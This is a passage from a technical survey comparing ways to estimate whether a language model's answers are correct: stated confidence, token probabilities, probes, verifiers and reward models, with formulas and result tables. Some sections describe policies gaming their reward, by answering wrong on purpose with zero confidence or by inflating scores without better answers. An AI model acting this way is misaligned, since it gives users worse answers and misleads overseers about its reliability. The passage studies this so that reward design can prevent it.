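Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by using an answer key. Their method, Rewarding Doubt, gives a policy that states confidence $c$ the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

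This is a verifier's training loss with the sign reversed, so the best value of $c$ is again the share $p$ of correct answers among those the policy can't tell apart. The slope of the expected reward confirms this:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dc}=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

The slope is positive when $c$ is below $p$, zero at $c=p$ and negative when $c$ is above $p$. At $p=0.7$, the average score is −0.61 for stating 0.7, −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. If $c$ were 1 for a wrong answer or 0 for a right one, the score would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so the method limits how close $c$ can come to 0 or 1.

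The policy writes its answer first, and training changes only how it writes the confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 10. It can't earn a higher reward by giving a different answer. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, counting an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. The results on test questions were:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
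| P(True) | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated confidence after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed at 63%. Rewarding Doubt improved both ranking and calibration, which PPO-M and PPO-C mostly failed to do. It also ranked answers better than a trained probe, although both had learned from labelled answers. Results were more mixed with other models. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe was slightly better at ranking and had a third of Rewarding Doubt's calibration error.

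Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, training on trivia lowered the model's ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised its AUROC from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639 but ECE stayed at about 0.29. Both AUROCs are far below the 0.859 on trivia, so an operator would need to test the model on the intended subject.

Wang and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.169 and AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.811. This supports the direction of the original result, although the remaining calibration error is much larger.

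Rewarding Doubt depends on reliable labels. For tasks without an answer key, Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest getting the correctness signal from a judge or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The formula would then reward honest predictions of the judge's or reward model's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong, much as CONQORD does.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

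Rewarding Doubt has to keep the answer fixed. If the policy could also change its answer, it could earn nearly the maximum reward of 0 by writing something obviously wrong and stating a confidence near zero. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.61 on average.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on answers and confidence together, with a reward $f(c)$ for correct answers and $g(c)$ for wrong ones. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, from which they had removed some of the texts. The table shows accuracy after training with six rewards:

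| Reward if correct, $f(c)$ | Reward if wrong, $g(c)$ | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The logarithmic and Brier rewards destroyed accuracy when they were the only rewards. Adding one point for a correct answer wasn't always enough. With the doubled Brier penalty in the fifth row, an honest report earns on average

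$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 0.5, so the policy does better by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. That explains why accuracy fell most on hard questions. With the logarithmic reward in the fourth row, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. With the reward in the last row, used by a method called RLCR, an honest confidence report earns $p^2$ on average, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always earns more.

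Tan and colleagues prove a general test for such rewards. They are safe in this sense if

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0\quad\text{for all } c,\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0)\ge g(0)$$

where the values at 0 are limits. The first condition makes honest reporting optimal. The second requires a correct answer with almost no confidence to earn at least as much as a wrong one. The doubled Brier reward fails this condition because $f(0)=-1$ and $g(0)=0$.

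Rewards that pass the test can still differ in how heavily they penalize overstated and understated confidence. One gives $c$ for a correct answer and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being correct is 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 lowers it by only 0.05. A Brier reward lowers it by 0.04 in both cases. In the experiments, rewards that penalized overstatement more heavily generally led to lower stated confidence, so a developer can choose a reward according to which error would do more harm.

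However, passing the test didn't guarantee good training. On easy problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, the reward $c$ or $c+\ln(1-c)$ gave an accuracy of 33%, while rewarding correctness alone gave 53%. The study used only small models, two Qwen models with four billion parameters or fewer and a similarly small version of Gemma 4.

### Why a good reward may not be enough

A policy learns only from the confidence values it states during training. Wang and colleagues show why this makes the high starting values of reasoning models hard to change. Suppose the policy states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns $u_i$ on average, and the average over all values is $J$. The update to the policy's preference for value $i$ (its logit $\eta_i$) is proportional to

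$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3, but the policy states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. With a Brier reward, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the policy stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. Stating 0.3 earns a higher reward on average in both cases, but in the first case the policy tries it too rarely to learn this quickly.

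After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH500, but its average stated confidence was only 10% lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. The developer samples 50 responses to each question and labels each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence stated in each response is then replaced with the average of its label and the model's success rate on that question. If the model solves a question 70% of the time, its correct responses get a confidence of 0.85 and its wrong ones 0.35. The training set has the same number of responses for each target confidence. The model learns to state its confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

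Starting Rewarding Doubt from this fine-tuned model raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.870 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.699 to 0.739 on the others. ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.143 on mathematics and from 0.240 to 0.189 on the others. Fine-tuning alone was less useful. It reduced ECE on both groups, but outside mathematics AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. There, the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

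## Reward scores and stated confidence compared

A reward model's score and a policy's stated confidence are based on different information. If a policy nearly gave a different answer, traces of that can remain in its activations and affect the confidence it states. A separate reward model receives only the text, but its training may have covered facts that the policy never learned, and it may make different mistakes.

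Suppose a small policy gives 1494 a probability of 0.5 as the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas and 1493 a probability of 0.4, then writes "1494" with no sign of uncertainty. A reward model that has learned the date can still score the answer correctly. One that hasn't can only judge whether 1494 looks plausible, so the policy's own probabilities are better evidence. But if the policy has learned a wrong date, it may give that date a probability near 1, and only a reward model that has learned the right date can catch the mistake.

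Before a language model writes anything, its activations already carry some information about whether its answer will be correct. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model would reach the right answer. After they removed the inputs with the smallest weights, the network predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons (single coordinates of the activations), even when the model had read only the question. Predictions made before the response were only moderately accurate, but those made at the end of it mostly had an AUROC above 0.8.

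Xu and colleagues call these value neurons. Switching off the top 1% of them in a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model cut accuracy on MATH500 from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Switching off random neurons changed it by less than two points. Accuracy on factual recall, which they tested in only one layer, changed by less than four points. They treat these results as preliminary evidence because the chosen neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations. A damaged model also has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution than in a one-line fact. Despite the paper's title, reading these neurons requires a probe on the policy, not a separate reward model.

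A policy can also include an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, which a scorer that receives only text can then use. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compared classifiers that predict whether an answer is correct from an ordinary solution with classifiers that are also given such an analysis. Among classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, those given the analysis had lower Brier scores. At seven billion there was little difference, so a large enough classifier may be able to find the same weaknesses in the solution itself.

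### Verifiers and calibration models

Han and colleagues distinguish a verifier from a calibration model. A verifier gives a response the same score whichever model wrote it, while a calibration model estimates how likely an answer is to be correct given how one particular model behaves.

When a scorer can't check an answer, its scores can be more accurate if they take into account which policy wrote it. Suppose policy A gets 90% of a set of obscure history questions right, policy B gets 40% right, and each wrote half of the answers. A calibration model for each policy would give 0.9 to A's answers and 0.4 to B's, for a Brier score of 0.165. A verifier that can't tell any of the answers apart can do no better than give them all 0.65, for a Brier score of about 0.23. But if the operator replaces B with A and keeps using B's calibration model, that model's scores will be 0.5 too low, and their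 Brier score will be 0.34.

The difference can come entirely from the training data. A verifier trained only on one policy's answers is close to a calibration model for that policy, because it learns how often that policy's answers are right.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to estimate confidence in their own text and compared the results with the confidence stated when prompted. For finished answers from Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.684 to 0.725 and lowered ECE from 0.220 to 0.154. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was nearly the same (0.703 and 0.708), and prompting had slightly lower ECE. The largest difference was on the 2024 AIME, where AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.813. That test has only 30 problems and the model solves few of them, so these figures depend on a handful of correct answers. Prompting used no labelled examples, so the comparison partly measures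 the value of labels.

### Access, cost, labels and gaming

The scores also differ in what an operator needs to use them and in how a policy could raise them without giving better answers:

| Score | Access to the policy | Extra computation per answer | Labels | How a policy can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or many with a written analysis | None for a raw number; correctness labels for training or calibration | State a higher number |
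| Token-based confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none | None for ranking; correctness labels for calibration | Write more predictable text |
| Probe | Activations | Almost none | Correctness labels for the policy's answers | Change the activations that the probe reads |
| Verifier | Text | One pass through a second model | Correctness labels | Write errors that the verifier misses |
| Scalar reward model | Text | One pass through a second model | Preferences for training; correctness labels for calibration | Use the length or style the model favours |

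Gaming matters mainly when a developer trains the policy to raise the score. Stated confidence is then the easiest to game, because the policy outputs the number itself. A scalar reward model is harder to game this directly, but many developers already train policies against one, and its scores may be least reliable on the answers this training produces.

### RLCR

*Beyond Binary Rewards* presents RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which trains a policy to answer correctly and to state its confidence accurately. The policy writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $c$ from 0 to 1. If $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

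$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

For an answer that is correct with probability $p$ and given with stated confidence $c$, the average reward is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. The policy maximizes this by stating $c=p$ and, as the last section explained, by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The researchers replaced the squared error with a logarithmic score to test whether this choice matters. In a toy task, the policy saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic score, it nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, which produced perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. With the squared error, accuracy was 34.4%. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. Tan and colleagues saw a much larger loss of accuracy with the same reward and a smaller model, so the risk of losing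 accuracy may depend on the model as well as the task.

The written analysis makes responses longer. On HotpotQA, RLCR used 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for a policy trained only for correctness. Leaving out the analysis reduced RLCR's responses to 113 tokens but raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Stated confidence against trained classifiers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* used Qwen2.5-7B in its main experiments, training one pair of policies on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. In each pair, one policy trained with RLCR and the other, called the plain policy here, received a reward only for correct answers.

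They scored the plain policy's answers with two classifiers and a linear probe. The classifiers, each a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B, took the question and the full solution as input. One was trained with logarithmic loss, as is usual for verifiers, and the other with squared error. The probe took the plain policy's final-layer activations as input. All three were trained on correctness labels, so they resemble calibration models for the plain policy. The comparison included no general-purpose reward model.

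The table gives AUROC followed by the Brier score. The first two columns of results are for policies trained on HotpotQA, and the last two are for policies trained on mathematics:

| Score | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Mathematics | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, stated confidence | 0.50 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Plain policy, answer-token probability | 0.72 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.52 / 0.44 |
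| Plain policy, probe | 0.55 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.19 | 0.53 / 0.33 |
| Plain policy, classifier (log loss) | 0.66 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.34 |
| Plain policy, classifier (squared error) | 0.65 / 0.22 | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 0.57 / 0.28 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 / 0.21 | 0.68 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.60 / 0.28 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning, stated confidence | – | – | 0.78 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.24 |

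On familiar questions, the better method depends on the subject. RLCR did slightly better than the classifiers on HotpotQA, but the classifiers ranked answers much better in mathematics. RLCR caught up in mathematics only after fine-tuning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. The improvements on HotpotQA are small in absolute terms. The plain policy got 63% of the questions right, so stating a confidence of 0.63 for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.23.

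RLCR's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar datasets, especially after training on HotpotQA. Always stating 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any dataset, and both classifiers did worse than that in both sets of unfamiliar tests. RLCR did better than 0.25 after training on HotpotQA, but after training on mathematics it did so only if it had started with the extra fine-tuning.

These comparisons use different answers: RLCR scores its own, while the classifiers score the plain policy's. On unfamiliar datasets, the fine-tuned version of RLCR often found the right answer in its reasoning but put an unrelated number in the answer field, and its accuracy was only 43.8%. When the researchers instructed it not to do this, accuracy rose to 49.8%, but AUROC worsened from 0.66 to 0.62 and the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.25. Part of its apparent lead may therefore have come from answers that were unusually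 easy to recognise as wrong.

Another experiment in the paper came closer to comparing the two methods on the same answers. The researchers started from the plain policy and trained only its analysis and stated confidence, leaving the reasoning and answer out of the loss. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed close to the plain policy's (62.0% against 63.0%), but stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 and a Brier score of 0.24, worse than either classifier. On the other datasets, it was about level with the log-loss classifier. The researchers suggest that the plain policy may have been a poor starting point and that training answers and confidence together may help. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who also kept the answers fixed, found that trained stated confidence ranked trivia answers better than a probe did, so the outcome seems to depend on the model and task.

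The researchers also trained two other models with RLCR, without classifiers for comparison. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of only 0.58, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than if it had always given its average accuracy as its confidence. It did much better on unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.17.

### Token confidence against ready-made reward models

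Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, compared a confidence score with existing reward models, but they used token probabilities instead of stated confidence. For a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and a final answer with $m$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the score is the average probability of the answer tokens:

$$s=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}p(a_t\mid x,r,a_{<t})$$

They tested it on RewardMATH, which has one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem. The scorer has to pick the correct one, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The researchers took most of the figures for reward models from the benchmark's creators:

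| Scorer | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1% |
| Answer confidence, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.2% |
| Answer confidence, Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 22.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B, the best of the PRMs | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, yes or no | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, rating out of 5 | 13.3% |

With models of about the same size, answer confidence beat the Skywork model but trailed the InternLM2 model by ten points. The scorers also had different base models. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, mathematical ability correlated at 0.83 with success at picking solutions by answer confidence, so Qwen's mathematical ability may explain part of its result.

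Fourteen other models wrote the solutions in this test, and Qwen only calculated how likely it would be to give the same answer after the same reasoning. The score therefore does not measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution. In that respect, Qwen worked more like a verifier than a calibration model.

Du and colleagues also trained their own reward model from Qwen2.5-7B on correct and incorrect solutions. It picked the correct solution only 6.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using the same data to train Qwen to be more confident in correct answers raised its success rate from 27.1% to 36.0%, and a second round raised it to 38.7%. Although the training data were equal, a reward model that does worse than chance is a weak baseline. It may have failed partly because it was trained on Qwen's solutions but tested on those of other models.

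When Qwen2.5-7B chose among 16 of its own answers on MATH500, selecting by answer confidence gave 72.2% accuracy, compared with 67.4% when selecting by its yes-or-no judgement. A majority vote reached 78.2%. The test did not include a trained reward model.

### Self-certainty

Answer confidence needs a short final answer. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that also works for open-ended text. At each position $t$, they measure how far the model's probabilities $p_t$ for the next token are from an even spread over the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary, then average over all $n$ positions:

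$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\bigl(V\,p_t(j)\bigr)$$

With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a value of 0, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The value has no upper limit, so an operator who needs a probability would have to calibrate it, as they would a scalar reward model's score.

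Among the measures tested, only self-certainty did not tend to rise with response length. Picking answers by self-certainty was more accurate than chance but less accurate than voting. With 64 answers per problem from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, picking the most self-certain answer gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 49.1% for the first usable answer and 63.4% for a majority vote.

Kang and colleagues describe self-certainty as scaling like a reward model, meaning that accuracy improves as the number of answers grows. They did not run a trained reward model, but they cite earlier work in which well-trained reward models beat majority voting. This suggests that such models might also beat self-certainty, although the earlier work used different models and data.

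### Reasoning or fluency

High token-based confidence could mean that the reasoning is sound or only that the text is fluent. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this by disrupting the links between reasoning steps before calculating the scores. They sampled ten solutions per question from each of three open models and picked one by self-certainty, average log-probability or entropy. In one condition, the scoring model had access to only the question and the current step. In others, they shuffled the steps or calculated the scores with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters.

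The accuracy of the selected answers usually changed little. Hiding the earlier steps lowered average accuracy across five benchmarks from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shuffling the steps lowered it by about two points for both models and raised it by two points for Phi-3.5-mini. Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mainly reflect fluency and familiar answer formats.

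A small change doesn't always support that conclusion. Qwen3-8B's selected answers on MATH-500 were correct about 95% of the time in every condition, but when nearly all ten answers to a problem are correct, even a random choice will usually be right. The choice mattered more on GPQA, where hiding earlier steps lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 45.5%, and using the small scoring model lowered it to 32.8%. On that benchmark, the score depended on the connections between steps and on the scoring model's ability.

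The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy on GSM8K is between 30% and 36% for each of the three models in one table but averages 90% across them in another, and several averages in the text don't match the tables. The general pattern is informative, but the exact effect sizes are not reliable. The researchers also propose a corrected score that subtracts half of the confidence calculated without context. In their table for undisturbed reasoning, it performed slightly worse than ordinary self-certainty on all five benchmarks.

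The experiment did not test stated confidence or a reward model on the disrupted solutions. RM-Bench showed that surface features also influence reward models' scores, so the experiment gives no reason to assume reward models would detect shuffled reasoning more reliably.

### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, all scorers rate the same answers and are evaluated against the same correctness labels. If each scorer rates answers from a different policy, one may look better because its policy makes more obvious mistakes. The labels also need to be accurate. If they come from exact text matching, a scorer trained on such labels can learn which wordings count as correct, while a general reward model can't.

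Each scorer should also have the same labelled examples for calibration. Otherwise, a test may compare a calibrated score with a raw one, as the HotpotQA test did with the calibrated classifiers and the raw answer-token probability. Fitting a curve to that probability could have improved its Brier score without changing its AUROC of 0.72, the highest in that test. The base models and their sizes matter too, because a large reward model may solve problems that the policy can't.

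Finally, researchers should report test results both within and across prompts. Suppose a policy answers an easy question four times, getting three right, and a hard question four times, getting one right. It states a confidence of 0.75 for every answer to the easy question and 0.25 for every answer to the hard one. A reward model scores the easy question's correct answers 1 and its wrong answer −1. It scores the hard question's correct answer 4 and its wrong answers 2.

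| Test | Stated confidence | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within each question | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC over all eight answers | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy of the best-scoring answer per question | 50% on average | 100% |
| Accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers overall | 75% | 25% |

The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between answers to the same question. The reward model always picks out the correct answer to a question, but its scores are offset between prompts, so they are a poor guide to which questions the system should answer. A study that reported only one kind of result could favor either scorer, depending on which kind it reported.

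Three studies come closest to a fair comparison, including Agnihotri and Kapoor's test with equal numbers of calibration labels:

| Requirement | *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Du and colleagues | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes stated confidence | Yes | No | No |
| Includes a ready-made reward model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same answers | Only for scores of the plain policy | Yes | Yes |
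| Same correctness labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equal calibration data | No | Not needed for ranking | Yes |
| Sizes of scorers | All about 7 billion | 1.4 to 72 billion | 8 and 27 billion |
| Results within prompts | Not for the classifiers | Yes | Yes |
| Results across prompts | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three compares stated confidence with a ready-made reward model on the same answers. An operator could do so by sampling eight answers to each of 500 questions, asking the policy for its confidence in each answer, and scoring the same answers with the reward model. The operator would then fit a calibration curve for each scorer using labels for 100 of the questions, and test on the other 400. To estimate uncertainty, the operator should resample whole questions instead of single answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

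## Combining reward scores with other signals

Combining an answer's reward score with its stated confidence works better than using either alone only if the two make different mistakes. If the policy and the reward model have both learned the same wrong date, for example, both scores will be high, and the reward score will make the mistake look better supported.

The studies below mostly combined or compared other signals, such as stated confidence and agreement between samples, and left out reward models. They show how combinations succeed and fail, but not how much a reward score would add.

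### Adding log-odds

Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and the operator has calibrated each signal separately. For one answer, the stated confidence gives a probability of 0.8 and the reward score also gives 0.8. The signals are independent given correctness if, among correct answers, a high value of one doesn't make a high value of the other more likely, and the same holds among wrong answers. The log-odds then add up. With $p_c$ for the stated confidence, $p_r$ for the reward probability and $b$ for the base accuracy,

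$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}+\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Both probabilities already include the base accuracy, so the formula subtracts it once. In the example this gives 1.39 + 1.39 − 0.41 = 2.37, a probability of 0.91. If the reward score merely copied the stated confidence, it would add no evidence and the right answer would still be 0.8. Here are other reward probabilities for the same stated confidence:

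| Stated confidence | Reward probability | Combined, if independent | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

A reward probability of 0.6 leaves the estimate unchanged because it equals the base accuracy. A reward probability of 0.7 raises the estimate even though it is below 0.8.

Real pairs of signals fall between independent and identical. Suppose two signals each have an AUROC of 0.75, and each is normally distributed within the group of correct answers and the group of wrong answers, with the same spread in both. The best combination has an AUROC of 0.83 if the signals are independent within each group, 0.78 if their correlation within each group is 0.5, and 0.76 if it is 0.8.

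The correlation over all answers overstates this overlap because two useful signals both tend to be higher for correct answers. In the example, they would have an overall correlation of about 0.18 even if they were independent given correctness. Measuring the correlation separately among correct answers and among wrong answers avoids this problem.

Reward scores and other confidence signals share errors when they come from the same base model or training data, or when both respond to fluent writing. If the policy is trained to match its stated confidence to reward scores, as in CONQORD, the two signals are no longer independent.

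### Fixed averages

The simplest combination needs no fitting. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer trivia questions and state their confidence. They then sampled three more answers per question and averaged the stated confidence with the share of those answers that matched the original. The results on 99 questions were:

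| Model | Signal | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Agreement | 0.765 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Average of both | 0.973 | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated confidence | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Agreement | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Average of both | 0.926 | 0.069 |

Averaging seemed to help one model and hurt the other, but the confidence intervals for all these changes included zero. One model made only nine mistakes and the other only eight, so the test could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

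For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer. Resampling often changes the wording without correcting the underlying error. A reward model might catch some of these errors because it is a different network, but Meyer and colleagues didn't test one.

Averaging an unbounded reward score with a stated confidence would be meaningless, since a score of 3.2 would outweigh any number between 0 and 1. Even if both are first converted to calibrated probabilities, their average can never exceed the higher one. Averaging therefore suits signals that carry mostly the same information, but it is too cautious for independent ones.

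### Standardized sums

An operator without labels can put two signals on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, did this with stated confidence and a measure of doubt in the model's written reasoning. The measure counts hedging phrases such as "maybe" and divides by one plus the number of checking phrases such as "let me check":

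$$\mathrm{HVR}=\frac{\text{hedging phrases}}{\text{checking phrases}+1}$$

Three hedges and five checks give a ratio of 0.5. A higher ratio indicates more unresolved doubt, so the method reverses its sign before adding. Suppose the ratio averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and stated confidence averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05. An answer with a ratio of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.85 is one standard deviation better than average on the ratio and one worse on confidence, so its total is 0. The phrase lists come from 90 unlabelled samples of each model's reasoning.

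The researchers tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, which makes 21 runs. The mean AUROCs were:

| Signal | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedging ratio | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence and hedging ratio | 0.790 |
| Stated confidence and length of reasoning | 0.775 |
| Disagreement among ten samples | 0.741 |

The sum beat stated confidence alone in 16 runs, lost in four and tied in one. The paper's significance test treats the runs as independent, but they share seven models and three datasets, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. Using the length of the reasoning instead of the hedging ratio gave almost the same benefit, and the difference between the two sums was not significant. Many reward models respond to length, so an operator who adds a reward score should check whether adding a word count works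 as well.

An unweighted sum of two signals can also do worse than the better signal alone. With Qwen3-4B, stated confidence was a weak signal, and the hedging ratio alone did better than the sum. Suppose two independent signals have the same spread, and the stronger has an AUROC of 0.80. Their sum does better than the stronger signal only if the weaker one has an AUROC above about 0.64. If the signals have a correlation of 0.5 among correct answers and among incorrect ones, the threshold rises to about 0.73. Before calibration, the scalar reward model in Agnihotri and Kapoor's test had an AUROC of 0.708 over all questions, so under these assumptions adding it to the stronger signal would help if the two were independent, but not if their correlation were 0.5.

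Pandey and colleagues also found that answers whose reasoning contained no hedging phrases, about a quarter of all answers, were correct 96.1% of the time. This pattern depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53% of its visible reasoning summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in seven of 775, and only four of those seven answers were correct. A system could release unhedged answers at once and compute a reward score only for the rest, provided labelled answers from the same model confirm that its unhedged answers are reliable.

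### Logistic regression on labelled answers

With labels, an operator can let the data determine the weights. Logistic regression fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+u\,\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}+v\,\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}$$

to answers marked right or wrong. If the signals are calibrated and independent given correctness, the best weights are $u=v=1$, with $a$ equal to minus the log-odds of the base accuracy, which reproduces the formula above. If one signal copies the other, the two weights add up to 1 and $a$ is 0. A sum of the weights near 1 is therefore a warning that the signals mostly repeat each other.

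Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined two signals in this way. One was semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The other was a correctness probe that read only the question. On TriviaQA, the separate signals performed as follows:

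| Model | Correlation between the signals | Probe, AUROC | Semantic entropy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.823 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.813 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.888 | 0.844 |

Many of Qwen's answers had zero entropy because every sample agreed, yet some were wrong. Entropy can't rank answers within this group, but the probe often scored the wrong ones as riskier. Averaged over the four models, combining the two ranked answers better than entropy alone on TriviaQA and two medical datasets. It also usually kept the error rate of released answers closer to the target. The main exception was MedicalQA, the hardest of the three sets, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably improve control of the error rate. The researchers fitted the regression on the same data as the probe. A probe looks more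 reliable on its own training data than on new questions, so the regression may have given the probe too much weight.

Stated confidence, like zero entropy, often leaves many answers tied, because many models give nearly every answer the same high number. An operator can test whether a reward model would help by taking only answers with a stated confidence of, say, 0.95 and measuring how well the reward score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the AUROC in that group is near 0.5, the reward score breaks the ties about as well as chance.

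Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, combined semantic entropy with verbal uncertainty, meaning the amount of doubt in the wording of an answer, such as "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". The model stated no number. Instead, a larger model rated how uncertain each answer sounded. The AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, were:

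| Model | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

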